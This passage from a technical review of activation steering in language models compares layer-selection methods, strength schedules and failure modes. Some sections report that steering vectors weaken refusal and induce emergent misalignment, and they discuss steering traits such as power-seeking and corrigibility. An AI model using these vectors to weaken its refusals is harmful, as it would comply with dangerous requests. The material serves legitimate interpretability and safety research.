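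At equal coherence, the same method beat prompting on persona traits by 12 points on Qwen and by about one point on each Llama. On formatting, prompting still led by about 14 points on Gemma-2-9B. Steering was far behind prompting in early 2025 and is now roughly level with it on some tasks, but only with trained vectors. On the persona task, training those vectors also requires a prompt that already works, because its successful responses are the training data. The vectors can still outperform the prompt because Heyman and Vandeputte discard its failed responses before training.

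Steering has had mixed results against fine-tuning. All-layer steering beat LoRA on AxBench, and the Gaussian schedule beat LoRRA-style adapters on MASK. But Kunda and colleagues found that adapters outperformed the vectors derived from them on every model, by 11 points on Qwen and by more than 30 on Mistral and Gemma. Unlike a fixed vector, however many layers it covers, a set of weight changes can have a different effect on each input.

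## Choosing the layers, their number and the strength

In a model with 32 layers, there are 32 ways to steer one layer, 496 ways to steer two and 4,960 ways to steer three. Each choice also needs a steering coefficient. Trying five coefficients takes 160 runs for single layers and 24,800 for triples, even if all three layers share one coefficient. In each run, the researcher steers the model on a set of prompts and scores the outputs. Researchers therefore use several methods to try to rank the layers before steering.

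### Sweeps and cheaper scores

Researchers usually run a full sweep, steering each layer in turn at several strengths and keeping the combination that does best on validation data. This is practical for a single layer, but the best layer varies with the trait and the model, so the sweep has to be repeated for each new trait or model.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, rank the layers with hidden states that the researcher has already collected to fit the vectors. They project these states onto the difference in means at each layer and compute the discriminability index d′:

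d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average scores with and without the trait, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations. If the averages are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the two classes hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ falls to 1 and the classes overlap heavily.

Hundia and colleagues tested this on five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Their full sweep covered 22 layers and five coefficients, or 110 runs per behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes 5 runs, and trying the top three layers by d′ one at a time takes 15. The table gives the median share of the full sweep's improvement that each shortcut kept.

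| Test | Source of the hidden states | 5 runs | 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text | Average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Free text | Last token before the reply | 80% | 99% |
| Free text | Last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

Using 15 runs instead of 110 is worthwhile, but the medians don't show some bad cases. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, the 15-run shortlist raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 32% to 76%, while the full sweep reached 96%. The test sets were small, with 50 questions or 32 prompts per behaviour, so differences of a few points mean little.

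*LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is meant for choosing several layers at once. It scores each layer on discriminability, which is how well the layer separates states with the trait from states without it, and on consistency, which is how closely the directions from individual contrast pairs agree. The scoring reuses the hidden states from fitting.

Two examples show why one criterion may not be enough. In the first, the trait shifts the hidden state by (1, 3) in half of the pairs and by (1, −3) in the other half, so the difference in means is (1, 0). If nothing else varies along that axis, the classes separate perfectly, yet the vector has a cosine of only 0.32 with the shift in any single pair. In the second, the shift is (1, 0) in every pair, but the topic of the prompt moves the state by up to 5 along the same axis. The shifts are identical and the classes still overlap.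 Steering could work well here because adding (1, 0) reproduces the trait's shift exactly, but the layer would rank low on d′.

LayerNavigator scores each layer separately, so its top two layers can be near-duplicates. It also doesn't determine how many layers to steer. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) does this with a threshold. It uses each layer's steering vector as a classifier on the data that produced it, and steers every layer where the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) exceeds 0.7. This threshold is low, because a classifier that labels everything as positive already scores 0.67 on balanced data.

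A geometric score can also show which layers to try first in a sweep. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* computes this score for each layer before any steering, from hidden states at the boundary between the prompt and the reply. Steering at a suitable strength more often worked well in layers with high scores.

### The best layer for reading may not be the best for steering

All of these scores except the last are based on how well a layer separates the two classes, so they measure reading rather than steering. In the 2023 happiness experiment, the fitting method that was best at reading the trait was worst at steering it. Hundia and colleagues avoid that problem by keeping the fitting method fixed and comparing only layers, but the best layers for reading and steering can also differ.

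Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose the layers for reading and steering Llama-3.1-8B separately. They read from the single layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC and steered a block of five neighbouring layers.

| Trait | Layer for reading | Layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
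| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the three traits, the best reading layer was nine or ten layers after the end of the steering block. Shortlisting layers by separation would probably have missed that block. Hundia and colleagues had little chance of noticing this problem because their sweep began at layer 10.

The two studies also measure success differently. To choose the block, Bajwa and Poesio showed the model a transcript without the trait, steered the transcript's tokens, and asked whether the trait was present. For each layer alone, they measured how far the answer moved towards the one the model gives for transcripts with the trait, then chose the five-layer window with the largest total. This measures the model's judgement of a text, and changes in that judgement didn't reliably carry over to what the model wrote. On new data for deception and high stakes, steering changed the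 judgement but barely changed the generated behaviour.

Bajwa and Poesio steer a block of layers because, they argue, the effect is spread over neighbouring layers instead of being concentrated in one. The measurements support a spread across neighbouring layers, but they don't show that steering the whole block works better, because Bajwa and Poesio never compared it with steering the best single layer in the block. The residual stream carries a shift at layer 11 on to layer 12, so adding similar vectors at either layer should have a similar effect even if steering one of them would be enough.

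Steering across the block may also have been too strong. Each vector was scaled so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average state without the trait onto the average state with it. This scale is sensible for one layer, but using it at five layers in a row can add the same change several times. With the difference in means at a coefficient of 1, judged sycophancy on mathematics questions rose from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, but coherence was only 4.2, compared with 9.2 at a coefficient of 0.5. At a coefficient of 2, coherence fell to 1, the lowest possible score.

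### A different layer for each input

The best layer may also depend on the prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, test this with a measure called steerability, which earlier work had introduced. For one input, they steer with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5 and compute at each coefficient α

m(α) = log p(y₊) − log p(y₋)

where y₊ is the answer that shows the target behaviour and y₋ is the other answer. They then fit a straight line to the seven values, and its slope is the steerability. A slope of 1.5 means that each extra unit of coefficient multiplies the odds of y₊ over y₋ by about 4.5. A negative slope means that steering backfires.

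The slope doesn't measure where the model started. An input with m(0) = −10 and a slope of 2 counts as very steerable, although the model would almost certainly still give the other answer at the highest coefficient.

Gadgil and colleagues used 13 sets of 1,000 two-choice questions. With difference-in-means vectors, choosing the ideal layer for each input raised average steerability by 55% over the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat and by 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The ideal layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, because they come from picking the best of 32 or 40 layers after seeing the results, which can't do worse than using a fixed layer.

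To get some of this gain without hindsight, they trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from an embedding of the prompt (a vector that summarises its meaning). They tried it with CAA and Learn to Steer (L2S), which uses another small network to compute a steering vector for each prompt.

| Vectors | Model | Fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Llama-2-7B | 1.26 | 1.50 | 19% |
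| CAA | Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.49 | 1.68 | 12% |
| L2S | Llama-2-7B | 2.10 | 2.36 | 13% |
| L2S | Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.89 | 2.07 | 10% |

With CAA, the predictor achieved roughly a third of the ideal gain on Llama and a seventh on Qwen. It also raised the share of inputs with a positive slope, from 75% to 85% on Llama. But on both models, replacing the CAA vector with an L2S vector at a fixed layer helped more than predicting the layer did, so improving the vector is probably the better first step.

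The predictor helped much more on the newer Qwen3-32B, where it raised CAA's steerability from 0.23 to 0.99. Steering at the fixed layer had barely worked on that model, with a positive slope for only 52% of inputs.

A predicted layer can work better than the fixed layer without being the ideal one. On two open-ended tasks, the network predicted the ideal layer only 40–45% of the time, but steering at its predicted layers still usually improved on the fixed layer. On the multiple-choice questions, steering each input at its second- or third-best layer also beat the fixed layer on average.

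#### Steering the top two or three predicted layers

Gadgil and colleagues then added vectors at the two or three layers that the predictor ranked highest. Each cell shows the steerability for Llama-2-7B first and Qwen-1.5-14B second.

| Test and vectors | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, CAA | 1.50 / 1.68 | 1.75 / 2.09 | 1.61 / 2.06 |
| Multiple choice, L2S | 2.36 / 2.07 | 1.19 / 1.15 | 1.06 / 1.03 |
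| Truthfulness, CAA | 0.83 / 0.83 | 1.34 / 1.39 | 1.53 / 1.95 |
| Truthfulness, L2S | 3.18 / 2.58 | 4.76 / 3.28 | 4.90 / 4.36 |
| Safety, CAA | 0.86 / 5.98 | 0.53 / 6.33 | 0.64 / 6.76 |
| Safety, L2S | 0.33 / 6.38 | 0.81 / 7.82 | 1.49 / 9.72 |

On multiple choice, two layers were best for CAA and one was best for L2S. On the open-ended tasks, three layers beat one in seven of the eight cases.

Steerability is a poor measure for this comparison, though, because it is a slope per unit of coefficient. Doubling the length of a vector doubles the slope wherever the line is straight, without improving the steering. Gadgil and colleagues don't describe lowering the coefficient when they add layers, so if effects added up, a second layer as effective as the first would double the slope. With CAA on multiple choice, the second layer raised it by only 16% on Llama and 25% on Qwen. A single layer with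 a larger coefficient might have done as well.

The drop for L2S is more informative, because a larger dose should have raised the slope, but it fell by about half. The L2S networks learn to predict the whole difference between the hidden states for the good and the bad answer, so adding it at two layers probably overshoots. It isn't clear why the same vectors worked better with extra layers on the open-ended tasks.

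The "open-ended" steerability figures compare the probability of a prepared good answer with that of a prepared bad one, and they don't rate text that the model wrote. Gadgil and colleagues did have another model rate generated text for fluency, repetition and coherence, and found no loss, but only for single-layer steering at a coefficient of 1.

### Searching every triple

A 32-layer model has too many sets of layers to test them all, but testing every set of three is feasible for one-word answers. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested every set of three in Llama-3 and Aya on their six traits, using 700 statements per trait to compute the vectors, 200 to train predictors and 100 for testing. "Gain" again means the increase in the probability of the answer that matches the trait.

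The layers that worked best were in the middle of both models, roughly from 13 to 19. The average cosine similarity between their vectors was 0.65 on Llama and 0.61 on Aya. Interactions between layers were tiny in both models. On Llama, combining two layers helped slightly less when their vectors were more similar, while on Aya there was no clear pattern.

A third layer often added almost nothing. In a third of the cases on Llama and 61% on Aya, the best triple for a question included one of the first few layers, where steering has almost no effect. That layer added 0.02 points on Llama and 0.15 on Aya. When the third layer was an active one from the middle of the model, it added 8.0 points on Llama and 7.3 on Aya. These larger gains don't predict what a third layer would add on a typical question, because the search included an active layer only where it helped, and adding one at a fixed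 coefficient also increased the total steering strength.

The next table compares ways of choosing three layers, each with a coefficient of 1. It gives the gain in percentage points, averaged across the six traits, for questions where the model initially gave the matching answer a probability below 99%.

| Choice of three layers | Llama-3-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same for all questions | 20.1 | 0.6 |
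| Best fixed triple on the training questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed triples, one for each predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Ranking predicted for each question | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best triple for each question, with hindsight | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Steering with LayerNavigator's sets of three layers did worse than no steering on three of the six traits tested on Aya, by 5.6 to 9.1 points. It helped on the other three, and on all traits tested on Llama. A separation score can evidently select layers where steering shifts some answers in the wrong direction.

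The predictor in the fourth row adapts the design from *Where to Steer*. It clearly beat LayerNavigator on both models, and when Nelwan and Wicaksono extended the comparison to 135 traits, it won on at least 132 with Llama and 122 with Aya. On the six main traits, however, it did no better on Aya than one well-chosen fixed triple. The Aya averages are unreliable because the model already gave the matching answer a very high probability on 80% of the questions, leaving only eight usable questions for one trait.

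### Predicting the answer instead of the layers

The third row of the table explains most of the predictor's success. For that method, Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether "Yes" or "No" matches the trait, and used one fixed triple for "Yes" and another for "No". On Llama, this did about as well as predicting a ranking for every question, and on Aya it did better.

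Knowing the correct answer helps because a fixed set of layers tends to favour either "Yes" or "No". On some Llama traits, the layers with the largest average effects made "No" less likely on questions where "No" was correct. On every one of these traits, the same layers raised the probability of "Yes" by about 10 to 19 points on questions where "Yes" was correct. The vectors may therefore push the model towards the word "Yes" as well as towards the trait. Nelwan and Wicaksono consider this possible but not established.

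The best layers depend to some extent on the individual question. Steering a question with the best layers for another question that had the same correct answer reduced the gain by 2 to 6 points on Llama and 4 to 10 on Aya. A better predictor could therefore make use of the differences between questions.

More fundamentally, the classifier already does the task. It picks the right word 96.6% of the time, so a user who only wanted answers that match the trait could print its prediction and leave the model unsteered. This wouldn't work for free text, where there is no single word to predict. The result is useful mainly as a warning about multiple-choice tests, where a method can appear to choose layers well largely because it predicts which answer to favour.

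All of these gains are in yes-or-no answers. A model can give the answer that matches a trait and then contradict the trait in its explanation, so a judge model separately rated how strongly the explanations endorsed the trait. Steering raised the average rating by 0.165 on Llama, to 0.640, and by 0.105 on Aya, to 0.449. This suggests that steering affects more than the yes-or-no answer, but no people checked the ratings.

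### How many layers, and how strongly

Nelwan and Wicaksono used two strength schedules and tuned neither. The uniform schedule applies a coefficient of 1 at every steered layer, and the other applies 1/√K at each of K steered layers. The table gives the average gain in points with three steered layers, again excluding questions where the model's confidence was already high.

| Model and choice of layers | Uniform | 1/√K |
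|---|---|---|
| Llama, layers with the largest average effects | 24.1 | 20.1 |
| Llama, best triple for each question | 32.5 | 23.6 |
| Aya, layers with the largest average effects | 14.6 | 10.9 |
| Aya, best triple for each question | 21.7 | 15.0 |

Lowering the coefficient reduced the gain in every row. It also shrank the advantage of choosing layers for each question, from 8.4 to 3.5 points on Llama and from 7.1 to 4.1 on Aya. Choosing layers carefully matters more when steering is strong, probably because strong steering at the wrong layers does real harm.

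The schedule mattered most when all 32 layers of Llama were steered. At a coefficient of 1, the probability of the matching answer fell by 12 to 32 points, depending on the trait. At 1/√32, or about 0.18, it rose by 8 to 12 points, and average perplexity rose by at most 14.

They also let the number of layers vary by question. Their procedure starts with the top-ranked layer and adds the next one in rank until the probability of the predicted answer stops rising. It used an average of 2.6 layers on Llama and 1.8 on Aya, and kept nearly all of the gain from using three. On Llama it also reduced the average rise in perplexity from 9.4 to 5.6. Almost all of that improvement came from one trait, the desire to create allies, for which the procedure also lost a third of the gain. For the other traits, stopping early used fewer layers without improving fluency.

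The model strongly preferred the other answer on 206 test questions, and on 155 of them it still did under every layer-selection method, including the exhaustive search. Larger coefficients might have changed more of these answers, but Nelwan and Wicaksono did not search over strength and layers together.

Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength, and their rule for free text is worth copying. They tried coefficients of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 at each layer and kept only the settings where more than 28 of 32 replies were at least passably fluent. They then chose the remaining setting with the strongest behaviour. Without such a filter, a judge can mistake nonsense for success, for instance by scoring gibberish as hallucination.

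### A practical procedure

These results suggest starting with one layer and adding others only if they earn their place. No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step has some support:

1. **Fit and rank.** Fit a vector at every layer and compute d′ from the same hidden states. For free text, average the states over the reply, since that gave the most reliable ranking. Set aside separate prompts for choosing settings and for the final test.

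2. **Build a shortlist.** Take the three layers with the highest d′ and add two or three from earlier in the model, in case the trait is easier to steer before the point where it is easiest to read.

3. **Set a common unit of strength.** Scale each vector so that a coefficient of 1 covers the gap between the two class averages at that layer, which makes coefficients comparable across layers.

4. **Tune one layer at a time.** Try about five strengths at each shortlisted layer, including some below 1. With six layers this takes 30 runs. Reject settings that fail a fluency check, then keep the one with the strongest trait. If it is good enough, there is no need for more layers.

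5. **Add a second layer at a lower dose.** Choose one that also worked on its own, preferably with a less similar vector. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.65, start at about 0.55 times the best single-layer coefficient at each layer. For three, start at about 0.38. These values keep the combined length roughly where it was, so any improvement is less likely to come from a larger dose. Then tune the strength again.

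6. **Compare at equal coherence.** Keep the extra layer only if it gives more of the trait at the same coherence, or better coherence at the same level of the trait. If quality falls as layers are added, lower the coefficients first, then recompute the later vectors with the earlier ones in place.

7. **Count the damage as well as the average gain.** On the final test prompts, record how many good answers steering spoiled. Include prompts that already show the trait and, for yes-or-no questions, equal numbers of both correct answers. If steering helps one group and harms the other, try a vector or strength that depends on the input before adding more layers.

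## Failures that more layers do not cure

Steering at a well-chosen layer and strength can increase a trait on average but still weaken it on a large share of inputs. Other failures come from the shape of the trait in hidden-state space, the model's own corrections as it writes, or unintended changes to other behaviour. Adding layers helps with some of these failures much more than with others.

### Inputs that respond in the opposite direction

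Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine how steering affects individual inputs. They fitted difference-in-means vectors on 40 datasets of two-choice questions and steered one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question they computed steerability, the slope that Gadgil and colleagues later used to compare layers. On many datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which means that adding the vector made the model less likely to show the trait on those questions. They call these inputs anti-steerable.

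The format of the questions explains part of this. The matching answer could be labelled A or B, and on many datasets "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues balanced the labels in the training data so that the vector wouldn't just point towards one of them. Steering still worked better for one label than for the other, and the favoured label differed between datasets. Suppose the slope is 2 when the matching answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No". The average of 0.5 looks like a modest success, although steering moves the model away from the matching answer on half of the questions. Correcting for the model's general preference for "Yes" wouldn't help, because that preference affects where the line starts, not its slope. The labels explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others.

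Largely the same datasets were steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The vectors also transferred fairly well to prompts with added instructions, but transfer tended to be worse when those instructions changed how the unsteered model behaved. This is a problem because people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states to find out why steering is unreliable. Across 36 datasets, steering the same Llama model moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% by dataset. Rewriting the training prompts didn't fix this: seven prompt formats gave vectors with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but the vectors worked about equally well. Agreement between contrast pairs did predict reliability, with fewer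 answers moving the wrong way when the individual differences pointed in the same direction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

Here μ is the difference in means, and the denominator is the sum of the within-class variances over all dimensions. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. Some of that correlation comes from vector length, because the vectors were not normalized and a longer vector raises both the ratio and the effect of one unit of coefficient. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the average cosine between μ and the individual differences, which doesn't depend on the vectors' overall scale, predicted steerability nearly as well.

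They also generated artificial hidden states in which they knew the true direction of the trait. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well μ recovered that direction. A low ratio is therefore an easy-to-compute warning, before any steering, that the vector may point the wrong way.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) clusters failed prompts into types. In the most common type, which accounts for 30–90% of failures depending on the family of target concepts, the prompt's hidden state had a negative score on the steering direction. The paper attributes this to missing knowledge, meaning the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. A negative score is weak evidence for that, since a model that represents the opposite of a concept would also produce one.

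Steering at more layers helps less when the inputs that respond badly at one layer also respond badly at the others. If the effect of steering follows a bell curve across inputs, with a mean 0.43 times the standard deviation, a third of the inputs respond in the wrong direction. Splitting the dose over four equally effective layers leaves the mean the same. If each input's deviations from the mean were uncorrelated across the four layers, the standard deviation would halve and the share responding in the wrong direction would fall to 19%. With a correlation of 0.9, that share would stay at about 33%.

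The evidence is mixed. Gadgil and colleagues saw fewer reversals on Llama when they predicted which layer to steer for each input, so some reversals depend on the layer. But Nelwan and Wicaksono spoiled more answers than they corrected when they steered the top five layers for every input. Choosing a better layer for each input is a more promising remedy than steering more layers for every input.

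### Vectors that steer backwards

Researchers usually choose a steering vector's sign so that a higher score means more of the trait, then add the vector to strengthen the trait. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found attention heads where adding the vector instead weakens the trait across inputs as a whole. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one head's vector separated wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding it made the model steadily less wealth-seeking.

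They studied three inverted vectors for each of 15 combinations of model and trait. They searched for the strongest cases, so this count doesn't show how common such vectors are.

Inverted vectors can often be identified by their effect on later layers. Torop and colleagues steered one head and read the later heads that also detect the trait. Adding a normal vector raised the later scores, while adding an inverted one lowered them, as if the trait were absent. The sign of the average change classified 82% of the vectors correctly, without the model generating any text. This doesn't explain the inversion, but perhaps some heads respond to a trait by writing an update that counteracts it.

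The finding matters for any method that steers many places at once. Inference-time intervention, for example, pushes all its chosen heads with the same sign. Suppose three heads have gains of 2, 1 and −1. Steering all three with a coefficient of 1 raises the trait by 2, which is less than the 3 that the first two achieve alone. Reversing the sign for the third head makes the total increase 4.

When Torop and colleagues reversed the steering on the heads their test marked as inverted, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments on free text. The gains ranged from 0.9% to 138%, and all three exceptions were on Qwen. Stronger steering is an unlikely explanation for the gains, because they retuned the strength and the number of heads both with and without the reversal, and allowed at most 5% of replies to be degraded.

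They tested heads rather than whole layers, but *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a similar danger between layers, citing earlier findings that directions for the same concept at different depths often don't line up. Adding them together can then weaken the effect and make the text less fluent. Differing directions don't necessarily interfere, though, because the layers in between can realign the vectors. Steering each layer alone and checking the sign of its effect is a more direct test, and it should come before combining layers.

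### When one direction is too simple

Suppose that hidden states lie on a circle and that a trait increases with the angle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The direction that increases the trait is (0, 1) at the start of this arc and (−1, 0) at the end. A single steering vector cannot match both directions, and a large step along it moves the state off the circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis, concludes that one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that a model represents non-linearly.

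Curveball Steering, the method from Raval and colleagues, adapts the step to the starting point. At one layer, it works as follows:

1. Fit a polynomial version of PCA, of degree 2 or 3, which maps each hidden state to a small set of new coordinates.
2. Compute the difference between the two class averages in these coordinates.
3. For each new token, map its hidden state into the new coordinates, add a multiple of the difference, and map the result back.
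4. Restore the part of the original hidden state that the mapping discarded.

A straight step in the new coordinates becomes a curved step in hidden-state space, so its direction and length depend on the token's hidden state. Raval and colleagues compared this with ordinary linear steering on two small models. The first four rows of the table show the largest rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The other four show the rise in a judge's rating (out of 100) of free text.

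| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
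| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight on free text, so the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering is too strong. The gain of 93.4 points on Phi is also hard to interpret. Linear steering barely changed that model's multiple-choice answers, which may mean that the layer or the range of strengths was poorly chosen. The table also compares the methods at their largest effects rather than at equal coherence.

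To show that the best steering direction varies between regions, Raval and colleagues split the hidden states without the trait into clusters and fitted a vector to each. For corrigibility in the Llama model, the cluster vectors pointed well away from the overall vector. But corrigibility was also the only multiple-choice trait in that model on which curved steering, which follows this variation, did worse than linear steering.

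The other evidence for curvature is the ratio of distances along a learned surface to straight-line distances in that surface's coordinates. This ratio can exceed 1 without curvature. If the mapping from coordinates to hidden states doubled every distance, the ratio would be 2 even in a flat space.

Other methods use several directions within a layer, but not all of them solve this problem. *Steer2Adapt* (2026) mixes basis directions, such as ones for the Big Five personality traits, and adds the result at every second layer from 8 to 26. The mixture can change from task to task, but it is still a single vector at each layer, so it can't follow a curve within a task. K-Steering, which Raval and colleagues cite, takes its direction from the gradient of a non-linear classifier, so the direction changes with the hidden state, as in Curveball Steering.

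Adding fixed vectors at more layers should help little here, because each layer would still push every region in the same direction. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method adjusted the steering strength for every token, but with one direction per layer it still couldn't reproduce the effect of some formatting instructions. Curved steps at several layers might do better, but Raval and colleagues steered at only one layer.

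### Models that return to the subject

A model can also recover from steering partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then, although the steering stayed on throughout, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

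The steering vectors were directions from sparse autoencoders, added at one layer to every generated token. Each vector's strength was set so that a first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model then counted explicit restarts and scored each attempt.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 replies, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of replies. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved on their first attempt in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies. The difference between the models may be due to size, training or architecture. The count also leaves out replies in which a model drifts back to the subject without announcing it.

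McKenzie and colleagues then found 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic replies. Setting all 26 to zero cut the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. When random features with similar activity were zeroed instead, the rate was 4.2%. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most of it still occurs without them.

A further control separates detecting the problem from overcoming it. An unsteered copy of the model received the off-topic beginning of a reply and continued it. This copy restarted the reply 7–13.5% of the time and nearly always succeeded. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted 2–3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, without any internal signal that the model is being steered.

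The second control tested whether the model stays on topic after correcting itself only because it has just written relevant text. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 without relevant text before them and 30.4 after a relevant passage from an unsteered run. Text that followed real corrections scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues infer that recent relevant text explains only about half of the recovery. The unexplained part is probably smaller than this suggests, because they took the real corrections from episodes in which the second attempt had improved, an advantage the comparison passages lacked.

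A prompt can strengthen the resistance to steering. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. This resistance could protect a model against an attacker who alters its hidden states, but it could also weaken steering meant to make the model safer.

All of these experiments steered a single layer, so the effect of multi-layer steering on resistance is untested. If off-topic text triggers the restart, spreading the same steering over more layers shouldn't prevent it. But vectors at later layers could also disturb the features involved in recovery, which McKenzie and colleagues read at layer 50, well after the steered layer 33. A fair test would set single-layer and multi-layer steering to the same first-attempt score and then compare restart rates. It should also include traits that suit the prompt, such as honesty, since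 a more honest answer contains no off-topic text to trigger a restart.

### Effects on other behaviour

Steering one trait can change another, as when a happiness vector made LLaMA-2-13B-Chat comply with harmful requests. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied a more systematic case in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment.

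They fine-tuned models on insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts. The average difference between the two versions' hidden states at each layer became that layer's steering vector. They added these vectors to the original model at two to four neighbouring layers, with a coefficient of 3, while it read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. The table gives the percentage of replies to 313 harmful requests that were both harmful and coherent.

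| Model | Layers steered | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11–13 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11–12 | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22–25 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22–25 | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 16–19 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 11–13 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.4 |

Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects on Qwen3.5-27B. Vectors from secure code produced no harmful replies, so the content of the training mattered. However, Cao and colleagues didn't scale the secure and insecure vectors to the same length, so the secure ones may also have steered the model less strongly.

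They conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than the fine-tuning the vectors came from, but they didn't compare the two at equal strength. Adding the vector once with a coefficient of 1 would move the average hidden state at that layer to where fine-tuning had put it. They used a coefficient of 3 at each layer, so steering four layers would add up to about 12 times the shift from fine-tuning if the vectors were alike and later layers simply copied the earlier shifts.

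The test also measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment originally referred to bad behaviour on open-ended questions, sometimes in models that still refused harmful requests, so the results are stronger evidence that these vectors weaken refusal across many subjects than that they give a model broadly bad aims.

Cao and colleagues' comparison of layers doesn't show whether spreading the steering over more layers makes this worse. Steering layers 22–25 of Qwen3.5-27B gave a rate of 33.5%, and steering only layers 24–25 gave 0.3%. They conclude that later layers don't produce the effect, but the second setting also steered half as many layers, so the total dose was smaller. Dose alone can make a difference that large. In another test, on layers 0–15, raising the coefficient from 2 to 2.5 increased the rate from 8.6% to 37.4%. At 5, the rate fell to zero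 because almost no reply was coherent. The figures are also noisy, since what seems to be the same setting for layers 22–25 gave 23.3% in the main comparison.

Spreading a vector over layers should reduce side effects only if the side effects differ from layer to layer. Suppose that each layer's vector carries 1 unit of the wanted trait and 0.4 of an unwanted one. If the unwanted parts all point in the same direction, steering four layers at a quarter of the strength adds 1 unit of the wanted trait and 0.4 of the unwanted one, the same as steering one layer at full strength. If they point in unrelated directions, their combined size is only 0.2. A vector that weakens refusal at one layer probably does so at neighbouring layers too, so the unwanted parts seem more likely to point in the same direction. It is therefore safer to test refusal and other important behaviour after steering.

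### Lost fluency and ability

More layers can help with fluency, unlike the other failures in this section. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1.4 million replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, each steered at one layer. The replies covered 150 concepts and 50 prompts at many steering strengths. With difference-in-means vectors, 16–22% of replies, depending on the model, showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. These rates pool every strength, including those far too weak or too strong, so a vector with a tuned strength would do better.

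As steering strength rose, the failures changed from text with no sign of the concept to incoherent text. For some concepts, the range of workable strengths between the two was very narrow. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 9–12%, compared with 21–30% for features such as asking a clarifying question. Fan and colleagues could often predict the outcome from hidden states at the first few tokens, which would let a user stop a bad run early.

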